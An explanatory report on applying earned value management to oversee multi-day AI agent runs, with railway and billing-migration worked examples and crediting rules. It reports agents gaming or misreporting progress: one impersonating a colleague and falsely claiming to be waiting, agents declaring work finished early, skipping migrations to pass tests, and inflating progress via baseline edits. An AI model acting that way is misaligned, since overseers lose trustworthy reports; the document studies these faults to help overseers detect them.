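# Tracking the real progress of long-running AI agents with lessons from earned value management

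## Earned value and the problem of watching an agent that works for days

Earned value management measures progress on a large project. Before work starts, managers split the job into pieces and give each piece a budget. When workers finish a piece, the project earns that budget, whatever the piece actually cost. Managers then compare the amount earned with the amount spent and with the plan. The US Department of Defense began requiring this method of its big contractors in the 1960s, and large public projects still use it.

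An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Some agents now run for days with little human attention. An overseer, either a person or another computer system, has to judge from outside whether the agent is making progress and whether it should continue. Managers of defense contracts had much the same problem, because the work happened in someone else's factory and most of what they knew about it came from the contractor.

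### Inside a run of several days

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. The harness gives the model the goal and the latest results, the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running tests, and the harness carries out the action and feeds back the result. Over several days, this loop may repeat thousands of times.

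A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run exceeds that limit many times over. The harness then has to drop or summarize old material. Often it closes the session and starts a new one, which continues the work from handover files that list finished tasks, remaining tasks and known bugs.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's billing software from one programming language to another. On the third morning, it starts a new session and reads in the handover file that the module for late-payment fees is complete. It has no memory of the work, so the file is its only evidence. If it wrote "complete" in the previous session after running only half the tests, everything it builds on that module from then on depends on the error. Wang and colleagues describe the same sequence in general terms, in which a false assumption enters the agent's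 work, persists in memory, and later leads to an action that changes an outside system.

They also studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered about 18 percent of the way through, and the typical gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. Those runs were short, mostly a few dozen steps or fewer, and an AI model annotated them, so the exact proportions may not hold for a five-day run. Still, a fault that enters early and shows up late is expensive when every hour of the run costs money.

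Small error rates compound over a long task, which is another reason to monitor an agent as it works. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p* to the power *t*, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents this formula only as intuition, since real models do correct themselves and their accuracy does not stay constant.

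Their experiment removed the need to plan. Each model got a dictionary of words with a number for each, was told which word to look up at every turn, and had to keep a running total. The best of the open models in the main test, answering without reasoning first, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns fell too, partly because the models did worse after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. That weakness is therefore largely limited to older models, but the experiment still shows that a model can be given a correct plan and fail to carry it out.

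While the agent works, an overseer with a dashboard will see the bill, the step count and the amount of code go up. All three can rise even when the agent is stuck.

Step counts are an especially unreliable measure of progress because failed attempts add to the count. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. They also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes and never copied the code.

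Lines of code are no better as a measure of progress. An agent that pastes the same tax rule into nine modules writes more lines than one that puts the rule in a single place, but it produces worse software. Deleting dead code is progress, yet it lowers the count. Spending is also a poor measure, because a day of failed retries can cost as much as a day of finished modules.

### How long a task agents can complete

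The overseer might hope that agents are good enough at the job to make tracking their progress unnecessary. The best-known evidence on how capable agents are comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve of the agent's success rate against human completion time and finding where the curve crosses 50 percent.

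On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a longer figure of about a working week and adds that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

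The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another. If the same factor held for the new tasks, 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

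A horizon measures how hard a task is, so even a precise one would not show whether a particular run is on track. METR also warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so five days of agent time may cover weeks of human work. The definition also excludes work that splits easily, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The billing job is only partly separable, because many modules can be translated independently but all of them must end up producing the same invoices.

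METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Faisal reports a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam estimated the length of real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. This is one person's calculation, and it isn't directly comparable with the 27 hours, which refer to a 50 percent success rate. But a gap that large is a good reason to measure the run itself.

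### Four miles of railway

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains earned value with the example of a railway. A contract calls for 4 miles of track in 4 weeks for $4 million. After 3 weeks, the builder has spent $2 million. The plan allowed $3 million by then, assuming an even pace, so the job appears to be under budget.

But the crew has laid only 1 of the 4 miles, so the job is 25 percent done. That mile cost $2 million and took 3 weeks. At that rate, the whole line will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

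All the basic terms of earned value can be read off this example.

| Measure | Meaning | Railway after 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at completion (BAC) | Total planned cost of the job | $4 million |
| Planned value (PV) | Budget of the work due by now | $3 million |
| Earned value (EV) | Budget of the work finished, whatever it actually cost | $1 million |
| Actual cost (AC) | Money spent so far | $2 million |
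| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV ÷ AC | 0.50 |
| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV ÷ PV | 0.33 |
| Estimate at completion (EAC) | Forecast of the final cost, here BAC ÷ CPI | $8 million |

A CPI of 0.50 means each dollar has bought fifty cents' worth of planned work. An SPI of 0.33 means the crew has finished a third of the work due so far, though this index becomes misleading once a project runs past its deadline. The $8 million forecast assumes the remaining track will cost as much per mile as the first mile did, which is only one way to forecast.

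The table also explains why the spending figures looked so good. The crew left $2 million of planned track unlaid and overspent by $1 million on the track it did lay, so the builder's spending was $1 million below plan. In symbols, PV − AC = (PV − EV) + (EV − AC), or 1 = 2 − 1. Anyone who looks only at planned and actual spending sees just the left-hand side, where unfinished work looks like savings.

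Because earned value is expressed in dollars or labor hours, a manager can add up very different kinds of work, such as GAO's examples of feet of cabling, sheet metal and design effort. For the billing job, these might be translated modules, converted customer records and rewritten tests. GAO adds that the program must break down into well-defined tasks. It also says earned value gives earlier warning than spending figures do. The railway example shows how that could happen, but not how often it does, because its numbers were chosen for the example.

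### From defense contracts to agents

In 1967 the US Department of Defense issued criteria that a contractor's own management system had to meet on large contracts. The department wanted to be able to trust the numbers these systems produced, but it did not prescribe particular software or forms. Industry later took over the criteria and reworked them into a standard with 32 guidelines, known as EIA-748. GAO notes that a 1994 law required the heads of civilian agencies to meet, on average, 90 percent of their cost, schedule and performance goals on major acquisitions, and to consider ending programs that fell far behind. Federal budget policy also calls for earned value management on major programs.

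The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, and had begun formal rulemaking by June 2026. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports four proposed rules, on subjects including competition, acquisition planning, terminations and protests. It is unclear from those subjects whether the regulation's earned value requirement will change, so a contractor would have to check the current text. The answer makes no practical difference to someone running an agent, because the earned value arithmetic does not depend on the regulation.

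Someone paying for an agent's work is in much the same position as a program office paying a contractor. The program office can't stand in the factory all day, and the agent's overseer can't read thousands of steps as they happen, so both rely on the worker's report. Planned value comes from the plan. The harness can track an agent's actual cost by logging the price of every model call as it happens, whereas a contractor's accounts may take weeks to close. Of the three numbers, earned value depends most on the worker's own report, and agents' reports on their own work are often unreliable.

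The comparison is also weaker because agents work on a much shorter timescale. GAO's *EVM Process* describes a work package, a piece of the job with its own budget and its own measure of completion, as typically lasting 4 to 6 weeks. Several whole agent runs would fit in that time. An overseer who wants to step in before the money is gone needs readings every few hours. The agent may finish only a handful of packages between readings, so they will fluctuate more than a contractor's monthly figures.

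Unlike a railway crew, an agent can be copied and restarted, which complicates the accounts a little. If three copies attempt the same module and the overseer keeps the best result, earned value goes up by one package while actual cost goes up by three attempts. Restarting sometimes fixes a bad run. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failures. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restart also does not undo what the agent has already done outside its own files. Wang and colleagues cite restored agents that can issue the same payment twice.

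Being able to copy an agent is a large advantage for anyone studying earned value management. With enough money, they could run the same project twenty times and check how well the early figures predicted the final cost, which nobody can do with a railway.

The most serious difference is in the plan. GAO breaks earned value management into thirteen activities, and six of them come before any work starts: defining the scope, assigning people, scheduling, budgeting, choosing measures of completion and fixing the baseline, which is the approved plan of packages, budgets and dates. Railway builders can plan this way because people have laid a lot of track and know what a mile costs. An agent's plan may be a list that the agent wrote in the first ten minutes and has been editing since. If the agent can change what was due by today, an SPI close to 1 is little evidence that the work is on schedule.

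Progress on the billing job is relatively easy to measure because the old program exists. Someone can list its modules before the run starts and later compare its invoices with the new program's. There is nothing so easy to count when an agent is looking for the cause of a rare bug or for a promising research idea.

### The billing run at the end of day 3

Suppose the company divides the migration into 100 equal work packages and budgets $50 to run the agent on each, for a budget at completion of $5,000. It plans for the agent to finish 20 packages a day for 5 days. Real packages would vary in size and difficulty, but equal ones keep the arithmetic simple.

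At the end of day 3 the agent claims 48 finished packages, and the company has spent $3,600.

The plan called for 60 packages by now, so planned value is 60 × $50 = $3,000. Earned value is 48 × $50 = $2,400. CPI is 2,400 ÷ 3,600, or 0.67, and SPI is 2,400 ÷ 3,000, or 0.80. The agent has finished four fifths of the work that was due, and each dollar spent has bought 67 cents' worth of planned work.

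The 48 finished packages should have cost $2,400, so the company has overspent by $1,200 on them. Spending alone would make the problem look half as large, because the company is $600 over its planned spending for day 3, and a busy week might explain that. The share of the budget spent would be an even worse guide to progress, since the company has spent 72 percent of the money to finish 48 percent of the work.

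Packages have cost $75 each on average so far. The remaining budget of $1,400 would pay for 18 more at that price, or 28 at the planned price, but 52 packages are left.

The agent itself reported the 48 packages as finished. Each one that turns out to be unfinished lowers earned value by $50 and the CPI by about 0.014, while the actual cost stays at $3,600.

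## Dividing the goal into checkable pieces and fixing the plan

Every figure for the billing run at the end of day 3 was calculated from a list of 100 packages at $50 each. With a different list, the same three days of work could have given a CPI of 0.94 or 1.33. The overseer therefore needs to settle the list before the agent translates its first module, and to control who can change it afterwards.

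### Listing the deliverables

GAO begins with a work breakdown structure, a tree that splits the final product into smaller and smaller deliverables. The tree must cover the whole job, and each program should have only one. It should match the cost estimate and the schedule so that managers can compare the actual cost of each piece with its estimate. On the billing job, the tree would include "a late-payment module that charges the same fees as the old one" but not "study the fee code", because an agent could study the code for a day and have nothing to hand over.

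An agent usually starts from a few sentences, so someone has to write the tree. The agent doing the work is a poor choice, partly because it would also be deciding what counts as 100 percent complete. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a coding agent given only a short prompt started building without first specifying the work, and ended up with fewer features than one that worked from a planner's specification.

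Anthropic's planner was a second agent that expanded the prompt before any coding began. Anthropic had told it to be ambitious, and it turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI level designer that the user had not asked for. This is the opposite fault for measuring progress, since the overseer would be tracking work that nobody requested.

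The overseer knows best what the company wants, but may not read a plan closely. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about plans that coding agents had written for them. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One of those five described a plan that relied on something blocked by a network restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. In a later test, 16 developers paid more attention to what the software should do and how to verify it when they could edit a structured plan piece by piece, but their reviews took longer.

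It makes sense for a second model to draft the list from the request and the old program, and for the overseer to look for what is missing. On the billing job, a script can do part of that review by flagging every module in the old program that has no package. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) contains instructions for deriving such a list from the wording of a task. The agent records exact names, error messages and forbidden tools, and leaves out unrelated cleanup. It also turns a requirement about sorting into several cases in which different sorting rules give different results, so a program that got one case right by luck would probably fail another.

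### Giving each package a test

GAO wants the teams responsible for the work to decide, before they start, how they will measure completion. For an agent, this means writing the test first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the same advice and recommends keeping the tests in a structured file. The test for the late-payment module could run 500 old accounts through both programs and require the fees to match to the cent.

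The tests need checking too. *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on agents that can recover from their own mistakes, used 82 tasks with a total of 640 ordered criteria. It checked each task in three ways. A reference solution had to pass, the untouched starting files had to fail, and a run that did things in the wrong order had to fail at the criterion whose precondition was missing. Most overseers have no reference solution, but the billing company can use its old program as one. It can also run all 100 tests on the empty new project before the agent begins. Any test that passes at that point would credit the agent with $50 of work it hasn't done.

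The size of the packages determines how often the overseer gets a reading of progress. At 20 packages a day, the agent should finish one about every 72 minutes. If packages were ten times larger, the overseer would wait half a day for each reading. Packages as small as a single function would give more frequent readings, but they would be too small to compare with an invoice.

### Weighting and ordering the packages

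A package's weight in earned value is its budget, so the budget should reflect what the work is likely to cost. GAO tells programs to draw on historical data for this estimate. The first run of its kind has no such data, but the company can collect some cheaply by having the agent finish one package of each type and recording what each costs.

Many agent checklists skip this step and just count items. Anthropic's guide includes a sample status file in which 150 of 200 tests pass, or 75 percent. If each of the other 50 takes three times as much work as one that passes, the job is only half done. The billing run has a mild version of this problem, because its equal packages give setting up folders as much weight as translating tax rules.

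The packages also need an order. GAO asks programs to link each activity to the ones that must come before it and to identify the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, which sets the earliest possible finishing date. Suppose most of the billing modules need a shared library for rounding currency. An agent stuck on the library could still finish 20 unrelated report templates and earn $1,000 without bringing the end of the job any closer. The overseer should therefore look at the packages on the critical path separately from the total.

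### Locking the list

Once the packages, tests, weights and order are settled, the overseer approves and locks the list. GAO wants programs to put the baseline schedule under configuration control, so nobody can change it without following a set procedure.

Anthropic has recommended a looser version of this for agents since 2025. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a first session in which an "initializer" agent expands the user's prompt into a file of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the file listed more than 200 features, each with a description, steps for checking it and a "passes" field initially set to false. Later sessions worked through the file one feature at a time. Anthropic introduced the file because agents tried to build the whole application at once, or saw earlier progress and declared the job done.

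Seven Mental, a blog that summarizes Anthropic's post, adds that the coding agent may change only the "passes" field. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models are less likely to casually edit JSON than a Markdown text file. The prompting guide also suggests telling the agent that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests."

An instruction alone does not stop the agent from changing the plan, because the agent can still write to the file. The overseer can keep the master copy outside the agent's workspace and have the harness accept only status changes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles further. A manager model owns the list but has no tools that act on the work itself. A worker model carries out one subtask at a time but cannot mark anything complete, and an item closes only after a separate auditor has inspected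 the result. *AgentEvolver* (2026) similarly uses the plan to keep the work on course, but does not treat a claim as verified just because it is written there.

The lock should cover what the agent must deliver and how the overseer will test it, but leave the method open. Anthropic kept technical detail out of its planner's specifications because an early mistake there could spread through everything built on it. Liu and colleagues, cited by Felder and colleagues, studied 16,991 runs of programming agents. They found that appropriate plans helped, poor plans did worse than no plan, and the agents frequently departed from their plans. Locking the list keeps the measurement steady, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the list.

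### Front-loaded and rubber baselines

GAO warns that a baseline can mislead in two ways even when the arithmetic is correct. A front-loaded baseline gives early tasks too much of the budget, leaving too little for later ones. In a rubber baseline, managers keep shifting budget during the job to match what they have spent.

Suppose 20 of the 100 billing packages are scaffolding, such as folders, build scripts and empty module files. An agent that sets its own weights could give them half the budget, or $125 each, which leaves $31.25 for each of the other 80. By the end of day 3, it has finished the scaffolding and 28 other packages, 48 in all. Earned value is 20 × $125 + 28 × $31.25 = $3,375, and CPI is 0.94, so the run looks almost on budget.

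If the remaining packages cost $75 each, like those so far, every dollar spent on them will earn only 42 cents, and CPI will fall from 0.94 to 0.67 by the end of the job. With equal weights, CPI would already have been 0.67 on day 3, when the company still had $1,400 of its budget left.

A rubber baseline can produce an even better figure. At the end of day 3, the agent notices that the finished packages cost $75 each and raises their budgets to $75. Earned value now equals spending, so CPI is 1. This moves the overrun into the 52 unfinished packages, which have to share the remaining $1,400, or about $27 each. If the agent also revises the plan so that only the 48 finished packages were due by now, SPI becomes 1.

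An agent can also raise its completion percentage by splitting finished work. If it divides each of its 48 finished packages in two, which is easy to justify as adding detail, it has completed 96 of 148 items, or 65 percent. If every item carries the standard $50, earned value doubles and CPI rises to 1.33. The overseer can prevent this by requiring the parts of a split package to share its original $50.

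In every row below, the agent has done the same work and spent $3,600.

| Baseline | Earned value | Share complete | CPI | Budget per unfinished package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked list | $2,400 | 48% | 0.67 | $50 |
| Front-loaded | $3,375 | 68% | 0.94 | $31 |
| Rubber | $3,600 | 72% | 1.00 | $27 |
| Finished packages split | $4,800 | 65% | 1.33 | $50 |

Two quick checks would catch all three faults. Unfinished packages should not have much smaller budgets than finished ones of similar difficulty, and the total should still be $5,000, whereas splitting raised it to $7,400. An agent can make these mistakes without intending to deceive. Setup work is the easiest part of a job to describe in detail at the start, so a hastily written list can end up front-loaded.

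### Work that turns up during the run

A list written on day 1 is rarely complete. GAO handles this with rolling wave planning. The program divides near-term work into detailed work packages and keeps later work in planning packages, larger blocks that have a budget but little detail. As the work gets closer, planners break them into work packages. The billing company might detail the first two days and leave "invoice comparison, $750" as a single block. Once the agent has seen the data, the overseer can replace the block with 15 packages that still add up to $750.

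Anthropic's planner design worked similarly. The specification stayed general, and before each stage the coding agent and an evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. The stage that included the game maker's level editor had 27 criteria.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an extreme form of short-range planning, in which the planner sets one small objective at a time, revises it if a necessary premise fails, and then replaces it with the next one. This may work well for steering an agent, but an overseer who kept only the current objective would have nothing to measure progress against.

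Planners can predict some kinds of later work before they know the details. GAO relays experts' advice to put expected rework in its own package. The billing company could reserve 10 of its 100 packages, or $500, for repairing and retesting modules that fail the first invoice comparison. Otherwise the agent would spend money on modules that had already earned full credit, and CPI would fall because of work the plan didn't include.

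GAO recommends that managers hold a management reserve outside the baseline for surprises. Programs typically set aside 5 to 10 percent of the contract value, which would be $250 to $500 here. If the agent discovers ten undocumented regional tax rules on day 2, the overseer can release $500 and add ten packages. GAO does not allow programs to use the reserve to offset an existing overrun, so the company could not apply that $500 to the $1,200 it had overspent by the end of day 3.

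Each change needs a log entry so that anyone can later trace how the baseline changed. For an agent, a short entry can list what changed, why, the budget before and after, and who approved it. The agent may propose changes, but only the overseer should approve them. The log also helps overseers who change their own goals. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising a computer-using agent, participants updated their goals when the agent ran into obstacles, and several wanted a clearer view of how the new plan differed from the old one.

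The overseer can then report progress against both the original list and the current one. If ten tax packages have been added and none of them is finished, the 48 finished packages are 48 percent of the original list and 44 percent of the current one. If the overseer had instead agreed to drop ten unfinished packages as unnecessary, the 48 would be 53 percent of the current list. The original-list figure shows how much of the first request the agent has completed, and the difference between the two figures shows how far the job has changed. Rebaselining, which means replacing the whole plan, restarts the measures and can suddenly make a troubled run look healthy, so the overseer should keep the old figures too.

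NASA committed to a cost of $9.7 billion and a date of November 2018 for its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, but its contractors measured progress against an internal target of December 2017. GAO found that the earned value figures gave little insight into whether NASA would keep its commitment. The billing company could make the same mistake of measuring against the wrong plan if it promised the new software in five days but tracked the agent only against a three-day plan.

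### What subgoal checklists have achieved

Several research groups tested lists like these in 2026, mostly to see whether they help agents succeed. An overseer also needs to know whether the share of items completed measures progress well.

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) compared the subgoals an agent completed on web tasks with the final results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task. One task, for example, required finding the right Wikipedia page to identify a college and then locating the college on a map. When the agent completed every item, it succeeded at the task 79 percent of the time. About 40 percent of successful attempts skipped at least one item, sometimes because the agent had found another route.

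The checklist was better as a rough gauge. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one would have the larger share of items completed about 84 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But Gemini also judged which items were complete, so the list and the checks were not independent.

The same researchers had Gemini review its progress against the checklist at every step. They also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with extra rewards for progress through the checklist's subgoals. Gemma's success rate rose from 6.4 to 43.0 percent, but training on example solutions alone had already brought it to 30.9. A fairer comparison is the best rival training method, which reached 35.1 percent on the same model.

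In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides successful past runs into ordered stages and uses similar runs to draft a plan for each new task. It moves to the next stage when a monitoring model judges the current one complete. A separate set of rules blocks impossible actions. When the researchers removed the stage plans but kept the rules, the average run on simulated household tasks grew from 14.6 to 20.3 steps, and the success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points.

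| Study | Model and tasks | Success without the method | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, websites | 23.0% | 32.1% |
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, websites | 35.1% (best rival training) | 43.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o, household tasks in text | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 3.7-Plus, work across several interfaces | 51.8% | 80.7% |
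| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 3.7-Plus, command-line tasks | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 3.7-Plus, desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, 34 desktop tasks | 20.0% | 34.3% |

Ma and colleagues normally used the same model as manager, worker and auditor, so a stronger planner cannot explain their gains. But their harness also gave the worker a fresh context for each subtask and added an independent audit, and the overall figures do not separate the effects of these features from that of the list. Wen and colleagues isolated the effect of the stage plan more cleanly, but their tasks ended within 50 steps, and neither study tested anything close to a five-day run.

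Newer models may also need less help from a list. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into stages, and the coding agent still worked coherently for over two hours. Anthropic kept the planner because the agent attempted too little without it. An overseer still needs work packages to calculate earned value, even if the agent can work coherently without them.

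### Work without a useful baseline

To write a baseline, someone has to be able to describe the finished pieces in advance and roughly estimate the resources each will need. An agent looking for the cause of a rare crash might find it in the first log file or never find it, so a report that the search is 60 percent complete would mean very little.

Work that people judge by taste has a similar problem. In Anthropic's web design experiments, an agent revised a page 5 to 15 times while an evaluator scored each version. The scores generally rose and then leveled off, but the engineer running the experiments regularly preferred a middle version to the last. On a website for a fictional museum, the agent had a polished, conventional page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped that approach and built a walk-through 3D gallery, so a progress chart made after round nine would have shown the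 page as nearly finished just before the agent abandoned it.

In such cases the overseer can track what the agent has learned and how much it has spent. For complex research, Anthropic's guide suggests that the agent develop competing hypotheses, record its confidence in each, and keep them in a file as a tree. The confidence levels are only the agent's opinion, but the overseer can repeat an experiment that ruled out a hypothesis. For the rare crash, a daily record could list the causes ruled out, the experiment that ruled out each one, any new possible causes, and the money spent. A spending limit for each question can replace a budget based on estimates.

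Parts of the job may still suit earned value. Reproducing the crash reliably and repairing it once the agent knows the cause are both deliverables with obvious tests. The overseer can give each a work package and a budget, and leave the search for the cause out of the percentage complete.

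## Choosing when a piece of work earns credit

Each billing package on the locked list is worth $50, but the overseer has to decide when the agent earns credit for it. Suppose the agent has started ten packages. Four have passed their tests, and the agent estimates that the other six are each 80 percent done. Earned value could be $200, $350 or $440, depending on the crediting rule.

### Ten packages under three rules

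Under 0/100, the strictest rule, a package earns nothing when it starts and its full budget when it finishes, so the four finished packages earn 4 × $50 = $200. Under 50/50, a package earns half its budget at the start and half at the end, so the six open packages add 6 × $25 = $150, for a total of $350. Under estimated percent complete, the six open packages are each estimated at 80% complete and add 6 × 0.8 × $50 = $240, for a total of $440.

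If the agent has spent $500 on the ten packages, CPI is 0.40, 0.70 or 0.88, depending on the rule. The same run can appear to be in serious trouble or only slightly over budget.

The $200 is based on four test results. The extra $150 under 50/50 is based on the six more packages that the harness logged the agent opening, although crediting an open package with half its budget is only a convention. The last $90 is based on the agent's opinion that those six packages were 80 percent complete. If it had estimated 50 percent for the same code, percent complete would also have given $350.

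GAO describes seven rules and says none is perfect for every program.

| Rule | Credit earned | GAO's condition | Nearest equivalent in an agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | Full budget at the finish | Package starts and ends within one reporting period | A module that passes all its tests |
| 50/50 | Half at the start, half at the finish | Small package, within two reporting periods | A checklist that counts "in progress" as half |
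| Weighted milestones | Sum of the values of milestones reached | Longer package, at least one milestone per period | Subtasks with points |
| Physical measurement | Budget × units done ÷ total units | Units relate explicitly to completion | Customer records converted |
| Percent complete | Budget × estimated share done | Estimate rests on objective, quantifiable work | "80 percent done" |
| Apportioned effort | Support budget × share of the related work done | No rule above fits | A second agent that reviews each module |
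| Level of effort | Whatever the plan allotted to the time elapsed | No rule above fits | A process that monitors the run |

### How the rules for measurable work mislead

If the tests are sound, 0/100 can only understate progress, and by no more than the combined budgets of the open packages. An agent that works on one package at a time never has more than $50 of uncounted work, which is 1 percent of the job. With six open packages, the gap could approach $300. The overseer can therefore make 0/100 more accurate by limiting how many packages the agent may open at once.

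Planned value has to follow the same crediting rule as earned value. The billing run's planned value of $3,000 at the end of day 3 assumed 60 finished packages. If the plan also counted half the budget of each package due to be in progress, an agent credited under 0/100 would look late even when it was on time.

The 50/50 rule rewards starting work. An agent that opened all 100 packages and finished none would earn $2,500, which is $100 more than the 48 finished packages had earned by the end of day 3. GAO's limit of two reporting periods keeps a package from holding unearned credit for long. A 25/75 split would halve the reward for opening packages. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026), a paper on measuring robots' progress, has a similar rule in which an incomplete attempt on an object earns half credit only temporarily. The robot also loses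 credit for an earlier achievement if it undoes the work.

Weighted milestones give partial credit for results that someone can check. A billing module might earn $10 when the new code compiles, another $15 when it passes its unit tests (separate checks of small parts of the code), and the last $25 when its invoices match the old ones. If all six open modules compile and three pass their unit tests, they earn $60 + $45 = $105, which brings the total for the ten packages to $305. This rule overstates progress when most of the money is assigned to the easy milestones, which is a form of front-loading within a package.

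Physical measurement works best when the units are alike. *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, limits this method to production of similar items. If an agent has converted 300,000 of 400,000 customer records, the work package is 75 percent complete by count, but the remaining records may include all the accounts with unusual contracts.

Counting passed tests is risky in a migration, because the old program passes them all. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 real software projects to move to a different language, framework, platform or build system. In 30 of 520 runs, the agent preserved the program's behavior by skipping the migration. The benchmark therefore checks first that the old technology is gone, and a submission that fails this check scores zero. The billing company can apply the same condition to each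 package, so a module that still calls the old program earns no credit, even if its invoices match.

A percent-complete estimate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. An agent can be wrong about work it calls finished, so its estimates for unfinished work deserve even less trust. The overseer can ask for a list of checkable items instead of a percentage. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, in which scores built from separate checkpoints agreed with humans more closely than overall judgments of a run did.

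### Supporting work and level of effort

Some work has no completion point of its own, so the apportioned effort method credits it in proportion to progress on the work it supports. Suppose a second agent reviews every translated module, and the company sets the review budget at a tenth of the translation budget. When translation is 48 percent complete, review earns 48 percent of its budget, even if the reviewing agent crashed on the first morning.

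The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires contractors to document the factor that links the two kinds of work and to base it on a historical relationship. The first agent run of its kind has no such history. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about 17 percent of its rounds on testing and verification when fixing software bugs. That share could serve as a first guess for testing, but it measures rounds rather than dollars, and a migration may need more testing. CMS also warns against letting a small package determine the credit for a much larger one.

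Level of effort is for work that produces nothing measurable, such as program management. The work earns its planned value as time passes, so it can never be behind schedule. If the company classed 15 of the 100 billing packages this way and spread their $750 over five days, the packages would earn $150 a day. An agent stuck in a loop for all of day 4 would still show $150 of progress for that day.

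GAO says that a program should scrutinize its use of level of effort if it covers more than 15 percent of the budget, but that this threshold is flexible because some contracts contain more unmeasurable work than others. DoD prefers to judge the nature of the work, and wants level of effort kept in separate packages. An agent run should seldom need much level of effort. The overseer can exclude the cost of monitoring from both earned value and actual cost, and compare it with a separate budget.

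### Spending as a measure of progress

Another method calculates the percentage complete by dividing the money spent by the forecast total cost. Malone and Edwards, in their 2019 conference paper *A Program Manager's Guide to Reliable Subcontractor Reporting*, call this unreliable because it is accurate only if the share of the forecast spent equals the share of the work done. They score a realistic subcontract in three ways. The budget was $21.5 million, and the subcontractor had spent $11.4 million and forecast a final cost of $25.1 million.

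| Method | Complete | CPI | SPI | Final cost implied by CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured work | 39% | 0.75 | 0.82 | $28.9 million |
| Spending ÷ forecast total | 45% | 0.86 | 0.94 | $25.1 million |
| Level of effort | 48% | 0.91 | 1.00 | $23.6 million |

The middle row is uninformative because its method sets EV = BAC × AC ÷ EAC. Dividing by AC to get the CPI cancels the actual cost and leaves BAC ÷ EAC, so the index depends only on the original budget and the subcontractor's own forecast. Using it to forecast the final cost returns the same $25.1 million the subcontractor forecast.

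The spending method also hides a warning. To finish for $25.1 million, the subcontractor would have to do the remaining work at an efficiency of 0.95, after managing only 0.75 so far. Under the spending method, the required and achieved efficiencies are both 0.86, so nothing looks wrong. Malone and Edwards, like CMS, still rate the method above level of effort. It can at least show a delay, and a higher forecast reduces the credit.

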